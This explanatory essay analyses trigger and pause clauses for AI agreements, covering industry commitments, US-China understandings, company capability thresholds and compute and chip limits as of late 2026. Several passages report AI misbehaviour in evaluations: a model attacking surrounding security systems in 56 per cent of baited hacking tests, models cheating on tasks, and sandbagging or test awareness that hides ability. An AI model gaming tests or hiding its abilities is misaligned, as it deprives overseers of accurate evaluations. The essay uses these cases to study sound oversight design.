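# Trigger and suspension clauses in AI agreements: evidence, burden of proof and discretion

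## What a trigger clause is, and what AI agreements contain so far

A trigger clause changes the parties' duties under an agreement when a stated condition is met. Negotiators have written such clauses into arms control treaties, trade agreements and banking rules for decades. For example, a trade agreement may let a country raise a tariff it had promised to keep low if a surge of imports hurts its producers. Companies and governments are now discussing similar clauses for AI, mostly to settle in advance when a developer should stop training or releasing more capable systems.

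In a recent example, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers of the most advanced models compare their progress using a common measure, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He also proposed, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that developers commit to limits they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour "achieves a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone is a successor to today's main monitoring method, which is reading the reasoning that a model writes down as it works.

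Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea, but it lacks important details. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki gave no value or date for the first limit. In the passage on limits, he also doesn't say who would check whether a company had stayed below the limit or whether the milestone had been reached, so OpenAI and its competitors would have to take each other's word on both points.

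### Pause clauses, escape clauses and "safeguards"

Pachocki's limits would form a pause clause, a trigger clause that stops or limits an activity when its condition is met. An escape clause, such as the tariff provision above, instead releases a party from a duty. One agreement can contain both. For example, several countries might promise to halt certain training runs once a warning sign appears, with each free to resume if another country secretly continues.

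Trade lawyers call their escape clauses "safeguards", but the word is ambiguous in AI agreements because nuclear law and AI companies use it differently. In nuclear law, safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. At AI companies, they are protective measures around a model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes of "strong safeguards for preventing its misuse" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A treaty article that lets a party "apply safeguards" could therefore permit it to escape its obligations, or require it to admit inspectors or improve its filters, so drafters should define the word or avoid it.

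### The five parts of a clause, and its two errors

An invented clause makes the working parts visible. If a model completes half of an agreed set of AI research tasks without human help, in two separate tests by an outside laboratory, and the agreement's secretariat confirms the result, its developer stops training larger models until the secretariat accepts a safety case for them. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.)

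The share of research tasks is the **indicator**. Here it is a capability threshold, which depends on what the system can do. The drafters could instead have chosen an observable indicator, which outsiders can count or find in records, such as chips, computing power or incidents. The two tests set the **standard of evidence**, which is how sure somebody must be before the clause applies. The secretariat is the **decider**. If the drafters had given that job to the developer, the clause would be self-judging, meaning that the party that invokes it also decides whether its condition holds. The halt on larger models is the **consequence**. It is narrow because the developer may go on selling its existing model. The accepted safety case is the **release condition**, which ends the pause.

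If a trigger clause leaves out one of its parts, whichever party is strongest when the issue arises will settle it. Without a standard of evidence, the parties will argue about test design while the training run continues, and if no decider is named, each party will decide for itself. A missing release condition does harm earlier, because a developer that cannot see how a pause would end has good reason never to start one.

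Amodei reports that Anthropic, in its latest pause, put off pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training, on a very large body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around it. He adds that no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical piece on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. It grants that the delay probably happened, since Anthropic had also disclosed one in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

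Even a complete clause may apply when there is no danger (a false alarm) or fail to apply when there is one (a missed danger), and reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 training runs would produce a dangerous model, and that a test catches 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 harmless runs. The clause then causes 18 pauses, half of them needless, and misses one dangerous run. If the clause instead requires positive results from two such tests, and their errors are independent, needless pauses fall from nine to about one, but missed dangerous runs rise from one to about two.

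It is generous to assume the tests are independent, because a model that conceals an ability in one test may well conceal it in the next, and a harmless model that confuses one examiner may confuse both. Even so, a stricter standard of evidence reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, and only a better indicator reduces both.

Errors have different effects in an escape clause. A false alarm frees a party from a duty it should have kept, and a missed case holds a party to a promise after the reason for it has gone. In the agreement with both kinds of clause, a mistaken report that one country is cheating would end the pause for everyone, possibly at the worst time, so its drafters might want to require only weak evidence to start the pause but strong evidence to leave it.

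### What exists in December 2026

No binding international agreement on AI is known to contain a trigger clause. The existing commitments are company promises, one voluntary accord between companies and the US government, and a few understandings between the US and Chinese governments.

The oldest of these promises is also the closest to a pause clause. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The first sixteen companies to accept them included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

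That is a strong consequence, but each signatory writes the indicator that triggers it. Two companies could have equally dangerous models, and one could stop while the other continued without either breaching the commitments. The companies also agreed to take outside views on their thresholds, including from their home governments, "as appropriate". But each company still decides whether its model has crossed a threshold and whether the remaining risk has dropped far enough to go on. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty.

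The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came more than two years later, on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Trump described it as "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The accord relies on the industry to regulate itself.

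The signatories have since accepted deadlines. Officials met them on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account of the result. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review compliance, which is softer wording than the rest.

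These duties follow a schedule and stay the same whatever a model turns out to do, so they are a poor substitute for a trigger. One item comes close to an indicator. The controls are supposed to ensure that models do not get into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such an intrusion leaves records that an auditor could examine, so it would make a usable observable indicator, but the White House named no consequence for one. The Accord would therefore provide an auditor to gather evidence and a board committee to weigh it, but no pause clause for them to apply.

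Governments have gone less far with each other. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed at the White House on an alert system for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Describing the purpose of both on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they would set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

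The channel has the beginnings of a trigger clause, with a serious incident as the indicator and an alert as the consequence. But Bessent did not define "serious", and each government would presumably judge its own incidents, so one with something to hide could easily stay silent. An alert also does not oblige anyone to stop anything.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing its scope in two ways in one interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first wording covers a targeting decision in a minor skirmish, but the second does not. VOA's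 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, so there is no text to settle which he meant. Under either wording, the agreement is a standing rule, with no condition that starts or suspends it.

News coverage up to 3 December records no newly signed agreement after Shenzhen. Part by part, the instruments compare with Pachocki's proposal as follows.

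| | Indicator | Standard of evidence | Decider | Consequence | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 (voluntary) | Risk thresholds that each company sets | Blank | The company | Mitigation; in the extreme, no development or deployment | The company judges the remaining risk to be below its threshold |
| White House Accord, 2026 (voluntary) | Blank | Blank | None for a pause; a board committee reviews compliance | Blank | Blank |
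| US-China incident channel, 2026 (political understanding) | "Serious incidents", undefined | Blank | Presumably each government | An alert to the other side | None needed |
| Pachocki's common limits, 2026 (proposal) | Text-prediction score "and other measurements", no value | Blank | Blank | Developers do not cross the limit | A milestone in monitoring, with one example |

The standard of evidence is blank in every row. A company does not need a rule of proof for promises it makes to itself, but the lack of one becomes a serious gap when two rivals have to believe each other.

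### Who wants a pause option, and who resists one

Much of the pressure for something firmer comes from the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to pause in its essay *When AI builds itself*, and in July the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* made the same call. An option to pause is a weaker demand than a pause. A pause clause provides such an option, because the parties agree on the machinery now and use it only if the condition is met. The critic at techtrenches.dev describes a slowdown pledge that Anthropic made in June as one that applied only if every rival did the same, and calls it a pledge "that never has to be kept". On that description, the pledge contained an escape clause, since a single rival that carried on would release Anthropic.

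At the end of November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. The law he outlines in the same essay would nonetheless contain pause clauses in the sense defined above. A new model much more capable than its predecessors could not help build the next one for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The government could also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, an expert agency would set those thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values.

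His outline covers the five parts more fully than anything in the table. It has a public decider, a consequence with legal force, and a kind of evidence-gathering through audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing tiers of capability, with a company proving that it has protected itself against the risks of a tier before it moves up. UA.News points out that they did not explain what role government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their scheme does put the burden of proof, the risk of losing when the evidence is unclear, on the developer.

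Some members of Congress want to go further than either company. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A permanent ban needs no release condition, so its drafters can skip the hardest of the five parts, but developers have no way to get the ban lifted by meeting requirements. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development.

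The US administration is the most visible opponent. VOA reports that Trump told the Shenzhen summit the US opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. But elsewhere he has taken a softer position. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as open to "reasonable" regulation, though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", and as saying that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, dismisses Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that a market leader shapes to hold back its competitors.

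These remarks combine two objections that need different answers. The first is cost, which a narrow consequence and a short pause could reduce. The second is the race with China. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a 90-day wait delayed a company by the full 90 days, it would use up at least a quarter of such a lead, which is awkward for Amodei. A clause that bound both countries would meet this objection, but a US law alone cannot.

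Beijing's position is harder to interpret because its public language is more favorable to control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". In that account, Xi proposed no limit on development and no condition that would trigger one. China also has a military motive for avoiding limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act faster than its adversaries.

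## Choosing what to measure: capability thresholds

Rivals can only agree to pause together if they share a condition for pausing, and the leading AI developers have mostly chosen capability thresholds. In February 2026, Anthropic explained why it had rewritten its safety policy and described the original 2023 version as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, for example in biology, the company had to apply stricter safeguards to it. This let Anthropic make promises in 2023 about abilities that no model yet had.

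### From a harm to a finding

The steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI starts with a severe harm, which it defines as one that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It then asks whether AI could plausibly lead to that harm, whether the tools of 2021 already made it possible, whether the damage would be immediate or irreversible, and whether tests can measure the ability involved. Three areas currently meet these criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, which OpenAI calls self-improvement. Nuclear weapons do not, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. Drafters should note that a list of capability thresholds covers only the dangers that somebody knows how to test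 for.

OpenAI then defines the ability at two levels. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must protect it before release. A model at the Critical level opens a new route "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must protect it during development as well. At that level, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has worked out what protection would be enough, which makes the Critical level a voluntary pause clause.

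Letting a novice try to build a biological weapon with a model's help would be too dangerous a test, so OpenAI uses smaller tasks as proxies. Its biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI picks in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the capability level. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attacks on the model by human experts, can check the automated result.

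A score also depends on how hard the testers try to get the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI tests with the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and the best available software for giving the model tools. It still treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. In an October 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but a treaty partner who received only the scores could not have known that these techniques were missing.

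Finally, somebody compares the results with the cut-off and makes a finding. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study. The group considers the scores but is not bound by them, and its finding "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Senior management then accepts or rejects the group's recommendations.

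Google DeepMind (2025) takes a similar approach, using thresholds it calls critical capability levels. It runs early-warning tests, adds a "holistic" assessment of the model, and then explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable. It also applies some protections before a model reaches a level, so there is less harm if the tests detect the capability late. In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, in some areas.

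### Where the wording needs a judge

The companies' definitions are more specific than the word "dangerous", but each contains a term that two honest experts could apply differently.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known threats | How much help is "meaningful" |
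| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), known chemical and biological weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use them | How much help is "significant" |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Whether the model really replaces such an expert |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", unaided | How many is "many", and what is "hardened" |
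| OpenAI, AI research, Critical | Outdo human research scientists, or cut the time for a generation of progress to a fifth | What counts as a generation |
| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Whether AI caused the doubling |

The two companies' biology thresholds for novices compare the model with different things, although they look alike. OpenAI asks how much the model adds to the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on novel weapons, Anthropic gives a world with the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline, and asks whether a team would otherwise have needed one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Testers can't make either comparison with a single test of the model.

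Anthropic and OpenAI both set numerical thresholds for AI research, but the numbers differ. Anthropic's policy counts the pace as doubled when one year brings the gains that would normally take two. In its example, a normal year brings 3 times the computing power and 3 times the algorithmic efficiency, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times, so a company reaches the threshold if it gains that much in one year. OpenAI instead requires progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. Its example is a model generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. A company that AI had made three times faster would be well past Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's.

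Even a company's own definitions can change. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its AI research threshold refers to a doubling of AI progress, not of researchers' productivity, because readers could take it either way. Doubling productivity may speed up progress by much less, since researchers may still have to wait for the same computers. The following month Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the danger better.

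Anthropic concedes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This is manageable for a company, which can quickly rewrite its own policy. Governments would have to renegotiate a treaty, probably when one party was close to the threshold and had the most to gain from changing it. Anthropic prefers that third parties judge whether each developer has argued its case well enough.

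### How the companies made the call

OpenAI has several times acted before it was sure that a model had reached a capability threshold. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it applied the protections for High cybersecurity capability as a precaution, without having established that the model was at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) refers to the model as the first that the company "treated as" High in cybersecurity.

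In August, OpenAI did the same at the Critical level, where more was at stake. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion, and before it had finished testing. It still tightened its security and paused some internal work on the model.

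Testers can show that a model has an ability if it succeeds at a task hard enough to demonstrate it. They can rule the ability out if the model fails an easier task despite their serious efforts to help it succeed, since a model that fails the easier task presumably cannot do the harder one. Once a model passes every easy test, testers can no longer rule the ability out, but they may not yet have written tests hard enough to confirm it. In the meantime, the accurate finding is "cannot rule out", and a clause that allows only "crossed" and "not crossed" would force someone to claim more than the evidence supports.

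OpenAI took 25 days to reach a firmer answer, and on 1 September it rated Astra Critical. It needed the time for further testing. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but a perfect score sets only a minimum on the model's ability. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome. Astra broke in far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke through the defences of both.

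This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but the threshold refers to "many" systems and "all severity levels", and OpenAI's published examples cover one browser, one operating system and V8. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, describes Astra as able to find new flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The threshold's wording, "without human intervention", is stricter, because a person who guided only some of the steps would still be intervening. OpenAI's finding may well be right, and it erred on the side of caution. A less cautious company with the same results could have used the same wording to conclude that its model had not crossed the threshold.

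Anthropic's findings on biology depend on a different kind of judgment. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the company's reasons for deciding that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. The model lacked open-ended scientific reasoning, was poor at sorting good hypotheses from bad ones, and misjudged how far to trust its own conclusions on novel work. Anthropic still protected Mythos Preview with filters and access controls. It similarly found that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reaches the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. A reviewer might agree with all of Anthropic's reasons but could not easily turn them into a pass mark that a rival would accept.

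For most of 2026, Anthropic grew less sure that its models were below its capability threshold for AI research. In February it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which partly met the requirements that a crossing would have triggered. By the time of Mythos Preview, it held the same finding "with less confidence than ever", according to *Overview*. In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research staff.

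In November the finding changed without a new test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as its co-author, compares successive versions of the document Anthropic filed with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. On 2 November the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The Romanian site Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), relaying Gizmodo, gives the same account. The day before the second filing, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment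 is uncertain".

The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's policy counts a doubling of progress that the company will "observe or expect". Zinner makes a good case for including expectations. Faster progress appears in a benchmark only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark will always decide late. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had noticed a past acceleration only after it happened.

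However, outsiders cannot check the finding. The filing does not name the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's evidence and said the company's redactions kept it from reporting some things, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic had redacted material that might help its competitors. A rival country would be in a worse position than METR because it would not see the unredacted version.

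### When the method decides the number

METR's review also shows how close a measurement can fall to a threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 per cent, and nobody measures the pace of AI research that precisely.

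The choice of method can also change the figure much more. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and compared the slope of the trend before and after it began to steepen. *Overview* reports a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date chosen as the breakpoint. The threshold is a doubling, so the low figure falls short and the high one is more than twice what is needed. Anthropic concluded that the threshold had not been crossed because it attributed the faster progress to human research advances, and its rule counts a doubling only if automation plausibly caused a substantial part of it. Two parties who agreed on the breakpoint could therefore still disagree about the cause.

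METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, has the same weakness. It is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

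If a treaty started a pause at 16 hours, Sol could continue on the lowest reading but would be far over the threshold on the other two, even though the model had not changed. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and that includes both readings that would start the pause. When a model completes nearly every task, there are few failures to show where its success rate should fall as tasks get longer.

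A model that cheats on a test has not done the task, but cheating can take skill, and the skill may be the dangerous kind. OpenAI built a test that planted bait around very hard hacking tasks, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the protections it has in normal use, took the bait in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. If a treaty counted every cheated run as a failure, a model that broke into the scoring system would look less capable than one that tried honestly and sometimes succeeded. Drafters would do better to count such a break-in separately, as a warning sign.

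Some tests turn out to be too easy to give a usable answer. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 that does not refuse harmful requests could run influence campaigns, and its score fell in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. Those are sound reasons to doubt the score, but a party reluctant to pause could give them about almost any test. A clause therefore needs to settle beforehand what happens when the agreed test is too easy. It could, for example, require the parties to treat the threshold as crossed until they have a harder test.

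### Models that notice the test

All of this assumes that the model does its best, which is becoming harder to take for granted because models increasingly notice that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe", and the company's policy mentions that AI systems may come to "detect and manipulate testing".

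A model that notices it is being tested will score lower only if it also holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. It would need some reason to do so, such as training that rewarded low scores on dangerous tasks. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the abilities it is still studying. It plans to find testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored.

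A company might also want its model to score low. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that auditors measure the abilities of companies' internal models, and that the government use the results to adjust how much computing power each company may use to improve them. The group warns that companies might make their models underperform on AI research tasks to avoid tighter limits. It thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the model extra training on the tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

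Both checks need access to the model and to the company's records. Without that access, a treaty partner who sees a low score cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability, the model held back, or the testers did not try hard enough. Underperformance makes a model look less dangerous than it is, and rarely more dangerous, so a low score from a party that wants to continue deserves more suspicion than a high one.

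### Why keep capability thresholds

Despite these problems, capability is more closely tied to the danger than anything else a treaty could easily name. A cyberattack or a new pathogen depends on what the model can do, whatever the size of its training run. OpenAI's framework covers smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones if their abilities are unexpectedly high. A trigger based only on the size of the training run could miss such a model. A capability threshold also leaves a company free to build a large model that turns out to be harmless.

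The precautionary ratings solve part of the measurement problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic both acted without proof. A clause could make this a rule by having a finding of "cannot rule out" trigger a pause. But each company made the finding about its own model, chose when to make it, and could have kept it private. A developer that expected a long pause would have good reason to keep testing instead of announcing doubt. The rule would also apply more often as models became too capable for the easy tests to rule out danger, until it covered nearly every new model. It would then be a general limit on development, and its drafters should either say so or tie "cannot rule out" to named tests.

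Capability is only a stand-in for risk, because a capable model that a company guards well may be less dangerous than a weaker one that anyone can misuse. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit the risk itself. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger of each company's work, and the government would cap it, for example at a 1 per cent chance per month of an irreversible AI takeover. The group concedes that such estimates are subjective, which makes the system easier for an incompetent or hostile government to abuse. Rivals would also find it even harder to agree on a more direct measure of risk than on a capability test.

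Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with milder consequences, before the AI research threshold. The AI Futures Project considers a similar tradeoff when it discusses which models companies may use to automate AI research. One version of its rule would allow only models below a certain score on the Epoch index, but the project calls this option more complicated. It prefers a version that would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which an auditor could check from the company's records without testing the model.

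## Choosing what to measure: computing power, chips and other observable quantities

An auditor can check some quantities without testing the model, such as the date it finished training, the amount of computation in a training run, the number of chips in a building and the number of accidents in a year. If rivals trusted the records, they could agree on these numbers much sooner than on whether a model's help is "significant". But the numbers are only proxies for the danger, and they tend to become worse proxies as developers improve their methods.

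### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with today's methods to end in catastrophe, chose much lower thresholds for a draft treaty that the US and China would lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would leave training runs below 10^22 FLOP unregulated, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and ban anything larger. MIRI's *Summary* gives a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason, write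 code and behave as an assistant. A lower limit makes sense for post-training because existing models would stay in use, and a developer could otherwise keep improving one without starting a new pretraining run.

Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are always banned, while crossing 10^22 FLOP triggers oversight. A developer who wants to cross the lower threshold must report its code, data and estimated FLOP to the treaty's technical body, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run. The technical body then monitors the training and can pause it if the findings are alarming. The treaty therefore uses compute to select runs for monitoring and the findings to determine whether to pause them.

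An inspector outside a data center cannot directly measure how many floating-point operations (FLOP) a training run uses, and would have to estimate the total from the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the time it takes. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At half that peak, 1,000 of them reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. Misjudging the share by a factor of two would make the estimate wrong by the same factor. If the threshold is 10^24 FLOP, that error hardly matters for a run of 10^26, but it matters a lot for a run just under the threshold.

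MIRI chose a training limit of 10^24 FLOP because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and it considers a limit that is too high much worse than one that is too low. The limit is below the computing power used to train two models that anyone could download in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). People could keep using both models but could not train new ones at that scale.

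That would be true on the day of signing, but developers would keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls r-fold each year, then after t years a limit of L allows any ability that would have taken L × r^t at signing. The table shows how much compute the largest run allowed under a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP would have needed at signing.

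| Years after signing | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

At the threefold rate, a developer could legally train a model equal to DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. At the sixfold rate, that would be possible after about nine months, and after two years developers could legally train models that would have been well over the EU's threshold at signing.

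Both rates are illustrations rather than forecasts. Anthropic's policy uses a factor of three as its example of a normal year's gain in algorithmic efficiency, and six stands for a period in which AI systems do much of the research. The real figure probably differs from one ability to another. MIRI also hopes to slow the fall by restricting research into training methods that need less computing power, but secret research would make the restriction less effective. Training small models on the answers of larger ones would speed up the fall. After two years the two columns differ by a factor of four, so a schedule of cuts written into the treaty at the start would probably be wrong.

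To keep the limit at the same level of ability, the parties would have to cut it after two years to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP at the threefold rate, or 2.8 × 10^22 at the sixfold rate. MIRI would let the technical body revise the numbers, subject to a US or Chinese veto, and test new models under tight security to find out what the numbers should be. Those tests would bring back the disputes about hidden ability and half-hearted testing, but considerably less often, because the parties would face them once per revision instead of once per model.

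A fixed threshold can also become too strict. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. A clause that paused work at that level would have affected one company in 2023 and much of the industry two years later, while missing stronger small models trained below the threshold.

### Chips

Chips are easier to track than the computations they perform. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A treaty body could therefore count new chips at a handful of sites. Chips already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose locating them through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The US and China would also gather their own intelligence, so neither would have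 to rely on the other's declarations.

MIRI would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly equivalent to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster. MIRI estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit corresponds to 48 to 160 home computers and would not affect household users.

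Sixteen chips running at half of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic would pass the 10^22 monitoring line in about two weeks, the 10^23 limit on post-training in about five months and the 10^24 ban on training in about four years. Lower-precision arithmetic could roughly halve these times. The 16-chip limit therefore protects the training ban well but the post-training limit badly, since a small group with an existing model could exceed the post-training limit at a site that inspectors would have no reason to visit. Several such groups could also try to link their clusters over the internet, and MIRI includes distributed training on its list of restricted research.

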